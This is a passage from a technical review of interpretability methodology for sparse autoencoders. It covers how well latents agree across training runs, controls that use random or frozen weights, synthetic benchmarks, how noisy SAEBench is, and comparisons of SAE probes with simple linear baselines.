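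$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i \ne j}} \cos(v_i, v_j)^2$$

On each input, S contains the 2k latents with the largest absolute pre-activations. Making their directions less similar brings the dictionary closer to satisfying the restricted isometry condition, under which each activation has only one sparse code.

The third change is an encoder that runs five steps instead of one:

$$z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}\big(M z^{(t-1)} + W_{enc}(x - b)\big)$$

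AbsTopK is the signed selection rule. The matrix M lets active latents raise or suppress others at the next step. If M is a full matrix, as the formula implies, it has 16.8 million entries for 4,096 latents, compared with 6.3 million in the encoder and decoder together. At 65,536 latents, M would have 4.3 billion entries.

On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and k = 40, the results were:

| SAE | Dictionary agreement | Overlap of active latents | Squared error |
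|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Signed codes | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Signed codes and similarity penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| All three changes | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The whole gain comes from signed codes. Adding the similarity penalty lowers both kinds of agreement on Pythia, although it raises the overlap of active latents from 0.52 to 0.59 on the image model DINOv2. The five-step encoder gives the best reconstruction but the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining problem is optimisation, since the encoder is expressive enough.

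On synthetic data with random directions, all three changes together raised dictionary agreement from 0.61 to 0.999. But the coefficients in that data can be negative, which puts ordinary TopK at a disadvantage. Signed codes can also make latents harder to use. In a test that removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier by setting latents to zero, TopK scored 0.38 and the signed variants scored between 0.29 and 0.35. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test favours TopK because zero clearly means "absent" in TopK codes.

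### Pooling latents from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues combine several independently trained SAEs into one. They pool the decoder directions, leaving out any direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool, and estimate how often each remaining direction reappears across seeds. They then use the 16,384 most reproducible directions as the starting point for a new SAE and train it briefly.

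The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and performed comparably on SAEBench. A modest number of source runs provided enough stable directions to fill most of the dictionary. Starting from the least reproducible directions gave much worse reconstruction.

The method therefore requires a handful of extra full training runs, plus any others needed to estimate the reappearance rates. High reappearance rates are partly guaranteed, because the method selects for them. A stricter test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate groups of seeds and compare them.

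Mutual feature regularisation trains two SAEs in parallel and penalises them for learning different latents. *Aligned Training* describes it as doubling the training budget. The method may improve both SAEs, but their agreement is no longer independent evidence that a latent is real. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite two methods that improved consistency by adding structure to the latents. One assigns different target firing frequencies to groups of latents. The other orders the latents so that increasingly long initial segments of the dictionary each reconstruct the activation.

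### Optimising the code for each input

A standard encoder calculates all the pre-activations in one pass, so no latent can adjust for what the others reconstruct. Suppose two decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, and the activation is (1, 0). The pre-activations are 1 and 0.6. If both latents fire, the reconstruction is (1.36, 0.48). An optimiser run on this input alone would set the second coefficient to zero and reconstruct the activation exactly. Training can correct the encoder for two directions, but one linear map can't cancel every overlap among thousands of directions in 768 dimensions.

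Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured how much this matters on synthetic data with 768 dimensions and about 60 features per input. They froze each trained decoder and replaced the encoder's output with coefficients optimised separately for every input. Recovery of the true coefficients is the average correlation between matched latents' coefficients and the true ones:

| SAE | Features | Dictionary recovery | Coefficient recovery, encoder | Coefficient recovery, optimised |
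|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| L1 | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Optimising the activations, rather than taking them from a one-pass encoder, helps considerably when the dictionary is nearly right but hardly at all when it is wrong. Doing this only after training is therefore not enough, so Choi and colleagues optimise the activations throughout training in their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). They reason that a decoder direction's gradient is proportional to its latent's activation, so wrong activations push the directions the wrong way.

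ConSDL has no encoder. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Sparse coding: it finds non-negative coefficients a that minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{dec}a - b_{dec}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$. An algorithm called FISTA takes 30 steps, each of which reduces the error, subtracts a small constant from every coefficient and sets negative values to zero.
2. Refitting: it keeps the same active latents, drops the L1 penalty and adjusts their coefficients to reduce the error. This corrects the shrinkage that the penalty causes.
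3. Penalising similar active latents: for each active latent, it finds the most similar other latent active on the same input. If their cosine similarity s is above a margin μ, it adds a penalty that grows with (s − μ)².

It then updates the decoder to lower the reconstruction error plus this penalty, holding the coefficients fixed.

An ablation on Pythia-160M, with 12,288 latents and an L0 near 128, shows why sparse coding needs the other two steps:

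| Version | Dictionary agreement | Explained variance | Dead latents | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding only | 0.29 | 69% | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| With refitting | 0.84 | 92% | 0 | 3,191 |
| With refitting and similarity penalty | 0.81 | 93% | 0 | 0 |

The similarity penalty appears to reduce agreement slightly, but duplicate latents, which are easy to match, raise the score of the version trained without it. When Choi and colleagues removed latents with a similarity above 0.6 to each other, that version's agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

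### How large ConSDL's gains are

The main comparison of ConSDL with six other SAEs covers GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two image models, at three widths up to 12,288 and three L0 values, with three seeds per setting. ConSDL averaged 0.84 for dictionary agreement and 0.78 for coefficient agreement, 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the other six.

That average includes some weak baselines, such as Matryoshka SAEs at 0.53 and 0.51. The gains are about 15% and 13% over TopK alone, which scored 0.73 and 0.69, and 1.9% and 13.3% over the best baseline on each measure. The closest baseline on dictionary agreement was MP-SAE, which picks latents one at a time according to what remains unexplained. But about a quarter of its latents were duplicates, so its score of 0.82 is probably too high.

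ConSDL's advantage is largest on images. On Pythia-160M, the best baseline had slightly higher dictionary agreement than ConSDL, and an ordinary L1 SAE almost matched ConSDL's coefficient agreement (0.76 vs 0.77).

The tuning also favours ConSDL over TopK. For ConSDL and the L1 SAEs, the team considered penalties that gave an L0 within 15% of the target, then chose the one with the highest product of dictionary agreement and usable latents. TopK used a fixed k, with no such selection. This difference alone could explain the 1.9% lead.

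ConSDL's reconstruction is sometimes much worse than TopK's, although Choi and colleagues describe the two as similar. On Pythia with 3,072 latents and an L0 near 128, ConSDL left 14% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5% for TopK. Its one-latent probing scores on language models were about the same as TopK's.

ConSDL is much slower than TopK. With 12,288 latents on Pythia, training took 10.45 microseconds per token on an H100 GPU, ten times as long as TopK. For 500 million tokens, that is about 87 minutes instead of 9, not counting the language model's own computation. Encoding new activations took 22 times as long, because every input needs its own optimisation. Both times roughly double when the width doubles. ConSDL also has more settings to choose, including the numbers of coding and refitting steps, the margin and the weight of the similarity penalty. Choi and colleagues haven't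 tested it on models with billions of parameters.

The baselines also provide evidence on the disputed question of whether L1 or TopK runs agree better. On GPT-2 small at an L0 near 32, L1 SAEs with 3,072 latents had almost no dead latents, and their agreement was 0.91, compared with 0.83 for TopK. With 12,288 latents, 7,243 of the L1 latents were dead and agreement fell to 0.42, while TopK agreement was 0.80. This supports the idea that dead latents explain much of the conflict between results on language models. On the image model CLIP, though, L1 runs agreed less well than TopK runs at the same L0 even without dead latents.

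### Which gains others have reproduced

| Method | Measured effect on dictionary agreement | Main cost | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE | 0.80 to 0.83 on Pythia-160M, with a shared start | Explained variance falls from 94% to 76% | No gain with separate starts |
| Weight penalty | Under 2% to about 35% of live latents shared | About 90% of latents die | None known |
| Aligned training | Higher throughout training on Gemma-2-2B | Almost none | None known |
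| iSAE, one-pass encoder | 0.81 to 0.86 on Pythia-160M | 8% more squared error | Smaller gain, from 0.73 to 0.77 |
| Pooled latents | Mostly stable latents, by selection | Several extra runs | None known |
| ConSDL | 0.73 to 0.84 over four models, compared with TopK | Ten times the training time | None known |

Only iSAE's gain has some independent support, and that support is limited to the dictionary. Choi and colleagues compared iSAE with TopK on Pythia, using 3,072 latents. Dictionary agreement between runs was the same for both methods at an L0 of 32 and higher for iSAE at 128 (0.79 vs 0.70). But iSAE's average coefficient agreement was much lower than TopK's (0.43 vs 0.69), which contradicts Nelson and colleagues' result that active latents overlap more between iSAE runs.

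That contradiction may come from how agreement was measured. Choi and colleagues report a coefficient agreement of 0.37 in one table and 0.59 in another for the same iSAE setting on CLIP. With signed codes, a latent can point the opposite way in another run, which flips the signs of its coefficients. A correlation that ignores the flip comes out negative and lowers the average. If the main comparison also ignored these flips, it would exaggerate ConSDL's 35.9% gain over the baseline average.

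The same team tried to include archetypal SAEs but couldn't get them to train stably enough for a comparison.

### Whether agreement implies correctness

Runs can agree without having learned any directions. If every run uses the same random decoder and never updates it, each direction has a cosine similarity of 1 with its counterpart in every other run. Researchers use frozen decoders like this as controls. The shared k-means start has a milder version of the same problem, because much of the final agreement exists before training.

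Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where they start out different and become more alike as they train. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data shaped the dictionary.

Making runs agree doesn't guarantee that they learn the correct directions. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary, and the correlation for coefficients was 0.99. These figures combine seven methods and 16 kinds of data, from easy to very hard. When the number of equally common features rose from 3,072 to 12,288, TopK's agreement fell from 0.97 to 0.15 and its recovery from 0.98 to 0.18. Differences in difficulty like this produce a high correlation even if agreement is a poor way to choose between methods on the same data.

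One hard setting, with 9,216 features of very unequal frequency, shows how it can fail:

| SAE | Dictionary agreement | Dictionary recovery | Coefficient agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-SAE | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| ConSDL | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Anyone choosing among the six baselines by dictionary agreement would have picked MP-SAE, whose directions were barely closer to the true ones than random directions were. In nine of the 16 settings, MP-SAE had dictionary agreement of at least 0.5 but recovery of at most 0.25. This may be because very common features give the activations a large mean, which many latents then share. Coefficient agreement was at most 0.12 in all nine settings, so checking it as well would have revealed the problem.

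The synthetic data also leaves out hedging and absorption, the errors that runs are most likely to share. Both arise from features that occur together, but the features in this data occur independently. ConSDL's L1 coding step probably rewards absorption as an ordinary L1 penalty does.

Feature splitting can also be reproducible. In ConSDL's larger image dictionary, six latents for details such as fur, tails and muzzles correspond to one "golden retriever" latent in the smaller dictionary. Across the four models, 45–55% of the reproducible latents in the smaller dictionary had at least two counterparts in the larger one, compared with 12–37% for L1 SAEs. Choi and colleagues interpret this as the larger dictionary capturing finer detail, but the results would look the same if ConSDL were splitting features that the model uses as single units.

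Low agreement between runs is more informative than high agreement. If two runs each have a latent within 20 degrees of the same feature, those latents are at most 40 degrees apart, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.77. If no latent in one run is that close to a latent in the other, at least one run has missed the feature. This assumes the feature has a single direction, which isn't true of the days of the week, because they are represented as a circle.

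To show convincingly that a method improves agreement, a paper should plot agreement over the course of training. The runs should use separately initialised decoders and centred activations, and the curve should start near chance. The paper should also report dead latents, duplicates and coefficient agreement. For interventions, Li recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have nearly the same effect on the model's output.

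## Checking a trained dictionary against random controls and known answers

The right baseline for an automated interpretability score of 0.9 is the score of latents with random directions, not the 0.5 that random guessing would give. A language model's activations already group similar text together, so even a latent with a random direction may fire on a recognisable kind of text. A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain a direction close to a given concept by chance. Among 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the one closest to a given concept typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it, more than five times the average magnitude.

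Interpreting a score requires a control, such as an SAE that couldn't learn the right directions or one trained on the activations of an untrained language model. On synthetic data, where the true features are known, researchers can count how many the SAE found instead of relying on proxy scores.

### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compare fully trained SAEs with three controls:

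- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and the decoder learns.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** both parts learn, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They recommend the following procedure for any new kind of SAE:

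1. Train the SAE and all three controls on the same data with the same settings. For the Frozen Decoder, draw the directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. For the other two, draw them uniformly.
2. Run every test that you plan to cite on all four.
3. Repeat with several seeds if possible.
4. Compare the scores test by test, without reducing them to a single pass or fail.

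On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160, the best control had an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained SAE. The control scored 0.87 to the SAE's 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 to 0.72 on one-latent probing, and 0.73 to 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test, RAVEL, replaces some latents' values at "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French, and the score averages these two kinds of success.

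Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests is not sufficient evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. That seems right, but the controls match trained SAEs less closely than these figures suggest, because no single control achieved all four scores. The results for BatchTopK at layer 12 were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
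|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder did well on reconstruction and editing but fell behind on probing, especially with five latents. The Frozen Decoder was better at probing but much worse at the other two.

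Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and controls, covering two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. With only three seeds per setting, the nonsignificant results are weak evidence that the scores are equal. The probing test was also the five-dataset version, in which a gap of 0.03 between two single measurements is within the noise.

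In the editing test, an edit that changes nothing fails to move Paris to Japan but leaves every other fact alone, so it should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the controls 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, the trained SAEs scored 0.53 and the controls 0.48 to 0.52. Apparently few edits worked with any of these SAEs, so the test had little chance of distinguishing the trained ones from the controls.

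### How much the softest control can learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. If r is the random starting direction and w is any direction perpendicular to it, the latent can end up at

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,w$$

Training can set w freely. A random start is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so w can point almost exactly along the feature, which gives the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. This is below the usual 0.7 threshold for a match, but about 36 times the average for a random direction.

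Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any latent can reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But this is the probability of an exact match, and a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly.

They also tried stricter limits with BatchTopK. The last row of this table is the Frozen Decoder with uniformly drawn directions, which can't turn at all:

| Largest turn allowed | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
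|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 26° | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 18° | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0° | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Probing and editing scores change little as the limit tightens from 37 to 18 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues take this as further evidence that the tests are insensitive to the directions. But lowering the limit from 18 degrees to zero cuts explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43 and the editing score from 0.68 to 0.56. Small learned turns evidently account for much of the soft control's performance, so its scores don't show what random directions can achieve.

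One-latent probing and automated interpretability don't follow this pattern, probably because they depend only on when latents fire. The encoder determines that, and it trains freely in both decoder controls, so the Frozen Encoder is the better control for these two tests. The Frozen Encoder does show a large gap in interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

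Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after seeing a JumpReLU run in which most decoder directions were still close to their starting points after 10% of training. Explained variance had reached 0.82 by then, compared with 0.86 at the end. They suggest that ordinary SAEs may also work mainly by combining nearly random directions.

Comparisons between seeds indicate that directions in well-trained SAEs move much further from their random starts than the soft control permits. Suppose two runs with different starting weights both learn a feature as well as the control's limit of 0.8 allows. Each latent has a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, and the rest of its direction comes from an unrelated random start, so the two latents have a similarity of only about 0.36 with each other. Song and colleagues measured an average of 0.79 between TopK runs on Gemma-2-2B. Agreement between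 independently started runs should therefore distinguish a trained SAE from the control more clearly than the standard tests do.

### Randomising the language model

Another control leaves the SAE alone and removes what the language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

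1. Replace the model's weights with Gaussian noise, using the mean and variance of each original weight matrix.
2. Train an SAE on the random model's activations, with the same text and settings as for the trained model.
3. Generate and score descriptions for a sample of latents from both SAEs.

They also tested a version that kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and, separately, Pythia's weights from before training. In a negative control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

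The SAEs were TopK with k = 32 and 64 times as many latents as dimensions. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model read passages with some tokens highlighted and judged whether the highlighted tokens matched a description of the latent. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped, while the negative control scored near chance. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores differed between trained and random one-layer models.

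A description such as "the word 'trainers'" can be accurate even for a random transformer, because the model still processes real text. The residual stream starts with the token's embedding, so late layers can still contain information about the current token. Random weights can also preserve sparse structure. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which combines new directions using the same sparse coefficients. An SAE can recover that structure.

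What the random models lacked was complexity. To measure it, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, in the passages where it fires most strongly. A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

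High entropy is a useful sign when the latent also has an accurate description. It isn't enough alone, because the negative control had high entropy too. A trainer can plot entropy against description accuracy for both SAEs and look for latents in the region where the random model's SAE has none.

The interpretability score was also insensitive to the SAE's settings. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with k = 4 and only twice as many latents as input dimensions. It reconstructed clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its interpretability scores were similar. Someone choosing the width or L0 by this score alone would therefore have had little reason to reject a very poor configuration.

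### Synthetic data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 features that occur independently, using settings matched to the data. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered just three features. With a long tail of rare features, TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9% even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

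BatchTopK probably failed on equally common features because training didn't reach a good solution, although one seems to have existed. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in how it divides active latents among inputs, so a dictionary that works for TopK should work nearly as well for BatchTopK.

*SynthSAEBench*, with its 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, gives a different ranking. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with BatchTopK and JumpReLU close to each other behind them. They did not train plain TopK SAEs, so their results don't contradict TopK's lead. But Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on the same benchmark and found Matryoshka in last place. The scores are the mean cosine similarity between true features and their closest matches:

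| SAE | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict:

- **Structure of the data:** *SynthSAEBench* has hierarchies and correlations, which Korznikov and colleagues' own data lacks. Matryoshka SAEs exist to handle hierarchies. Without any, the nested levels have the costs of narrow dictionaries and little benefit. This can't explain why the rankings also differ on *SynthSAEBench* itself.
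- **Training recipe:** Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own synthetic test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned theirs for the benchmark. For JumpReLU, they set the bandwidth and the starting thresholds to 1. For Matryoshka SAEs, they gave each level its own auxiliary loss, which left fewer dead latents and improved the results.
- **L0:** an average sample contains 34 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried L0s from 15 to 45, while 100 is about three times the true number.
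- **Width and scoring:** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 4,096 latents and matched them one-to-one with features. TopK's 0.83 is too high for 4,096 latents if the average covers all 16,384 features. Even if every latent were an equal blend of four perpendicular features, the average would be only 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues must have used wider SAEs or averaged over fewer features.

The training recipe and the width seem the most likely causes. Training all four kinds of SAE with the benchmark's standard recipe and 4,096 latents would test this. For now, neither ranking is a good reason to choose an architecture. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen controls remained competitive, and Korznikov and colleagues call the advantage an artefact of the simplified data. TopK was similarly sensitive in Choi and colleagues' experiments, where its recovery fell from near-perfect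 to almost none as they added features.

Synthetic data is more useful for showing why a method fails. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same features. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and most SAEs explained less variance. MP-SAE, which selects latents one at a time, explained more variance, but its latents matched the true features less well. It was evidently using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error. On a real language model, where the true features aren't known, researchers would have seen only the better reconstruction.

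Training one SAE on *SynthSAEBench* takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, so researchers can test a new recipe with several seeds before using it on a language model. If the resulting SAEs recover far fewer features than the published ones do, something in the training is probably wrong.

### How noisy SAEBench is

The noise in *SAEBench* limits how much anyone can learn from small differences in score. Chanin, whose thresholds for probing and automated interpretability came up earlier, sets each one at about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five repeats, for 95% confidence. For the tests that intervene on latents, the thresholds are:

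| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, changing the target fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 |

Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and tests whether switching off a few latents removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the latents for one class harms that class's classifier more than the others. With 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference in score is nearly as large as the average score.

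A worse problem than noise is that scores on these two tests fell during training when 500 latents were switched off, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Even with 10 latents, spurious correlation removal scores declined during training for both BatchTopK SAEs that Chanin tracked. On synthetic data, scores on that test with many latents removed were negatively correlated with true quality. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs. The earlier evidence that Matryoshka SAEs isolate concepts better is weaker as a result, because it comes partly from tests of this kind. The lower absorption rates of Matryoshka SAEs and their results on *SynthSAEBench* don't depend on these tests.

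Training a new SAE adds variation that doesn't show up when a test is repeated on the same SAE. To measure this variation, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of levels, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants more clearly than chance would. Four measured reconstruction, two measured probing on the set of 113 tasks (with one and five latents), and one was the overall RAVEL score. On several other metrics, including one-latent probing with the original five datasets, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

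The metrics' rankings of these similar SAEs also hardly agreed. Their average rank correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a set of SAEs that differed much more in architecture and L0. With the original datasets, the rankings by one-latent and ten-latent probing had a correlation of −0.4.

Averaging over seeds helps, but it can be expensive. A common rule of thumb for the number of runs per setting is

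$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where s is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference you want to detect with 80% probability. Korznikov and colleagues' trained BatchTopK SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.026 on one-latent probing. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would therefore take about 12 runs per setting, and a difference of 0.01 would take over 100. Each of their runs took about 12 hours on an A100 GPU, so even the larger difference would require nearly 300 GPU-hours for two settings.

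SAEBench can therefore rule out a setting that does much worse than others, but it usually can't distinguish between similar ones. Its best test for a sweep over width or L0 is the 113-task version of probing, and anyone using it should train at least three seeds at the most promising settings. If the score ranges across seeds overlap, the choice should depend on cost or the intended use. Picking the highest score from a large sweep with one seed per setting mostly selects for luck, and so does reporting whichever of the 34 metrics favours a new method.

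### Comparing SAEs with simple baselines

A dictionary can beat every random control and still be less useful than a simpler method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the Gemma Scope SAE latents that differed most between the two classes, usually the top 16 or 128.

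They compared the methods as follows:

1. For each task, tune all the baselines and select the one that does best on validation data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the pool and select again.
3. Compare the two selected methods on separate test data.

This measures what SAEs add for someone who already has the other methods. It also prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data.

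With plenty of balanced data, step 2 selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no average improvement with small or unbalanced training sets, although using a few meaningful latents might be expected to reduce overfitting when examples are scarce. In direct comparisons, logistic regression on the activations did at least as well as SAE probes when some training labels were wrong, and better when the test data differed from the training data.

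Such a shift can break an SAE probe. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99 (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one). On French text, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

The choice of baseline had a large effect. SAE probes that used only the last token of each text beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. In a test on 60 of the tasks, probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text won on 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% after Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. In a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

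These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as ordinary classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether their latents are real features. Logistic regression can already use any direction in the activations, so an SAE can help only by narrowing the choice of directions. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might offer only a small advantage. The SAEs may also have performed worse because their L0 was too low, although the team used the highest L0 available at each width.

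In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to practical use: detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being. Some of its members nevertheless worked on Gemma Scope 2, which came out later that year.

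The evidence on steering is more divided. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. A response to it, mentioned on the Stanford page *Methodological disaster zone*, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Anyone planning to steer with SAE latents should test both approaches on their own task and tune the baseline as much as the SAE.

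To test a claim about a particular latent, researchers can use other latents in the same SAE as the baseline. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* proposes this for a small network that forecasts stock-market volatility. It compares the effect of intervening on the chosen latent with the effects of intervening on matched random latents, and gives confidence intervals. If the effects are similar, the intervention is no evidence that the chosen latent represents the concept attributed to it.

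SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human from AI-generated text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. It was detecting a flaw in the dataset, where AI text more often ended with a full stop and human text with a space. They later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running the logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and reading the text where it responded most strongly. The SAE was still convenient because public tools already provide descriptions and examples for its latents. An SAE can also separate several patterns that a single classifier would combine into one score.
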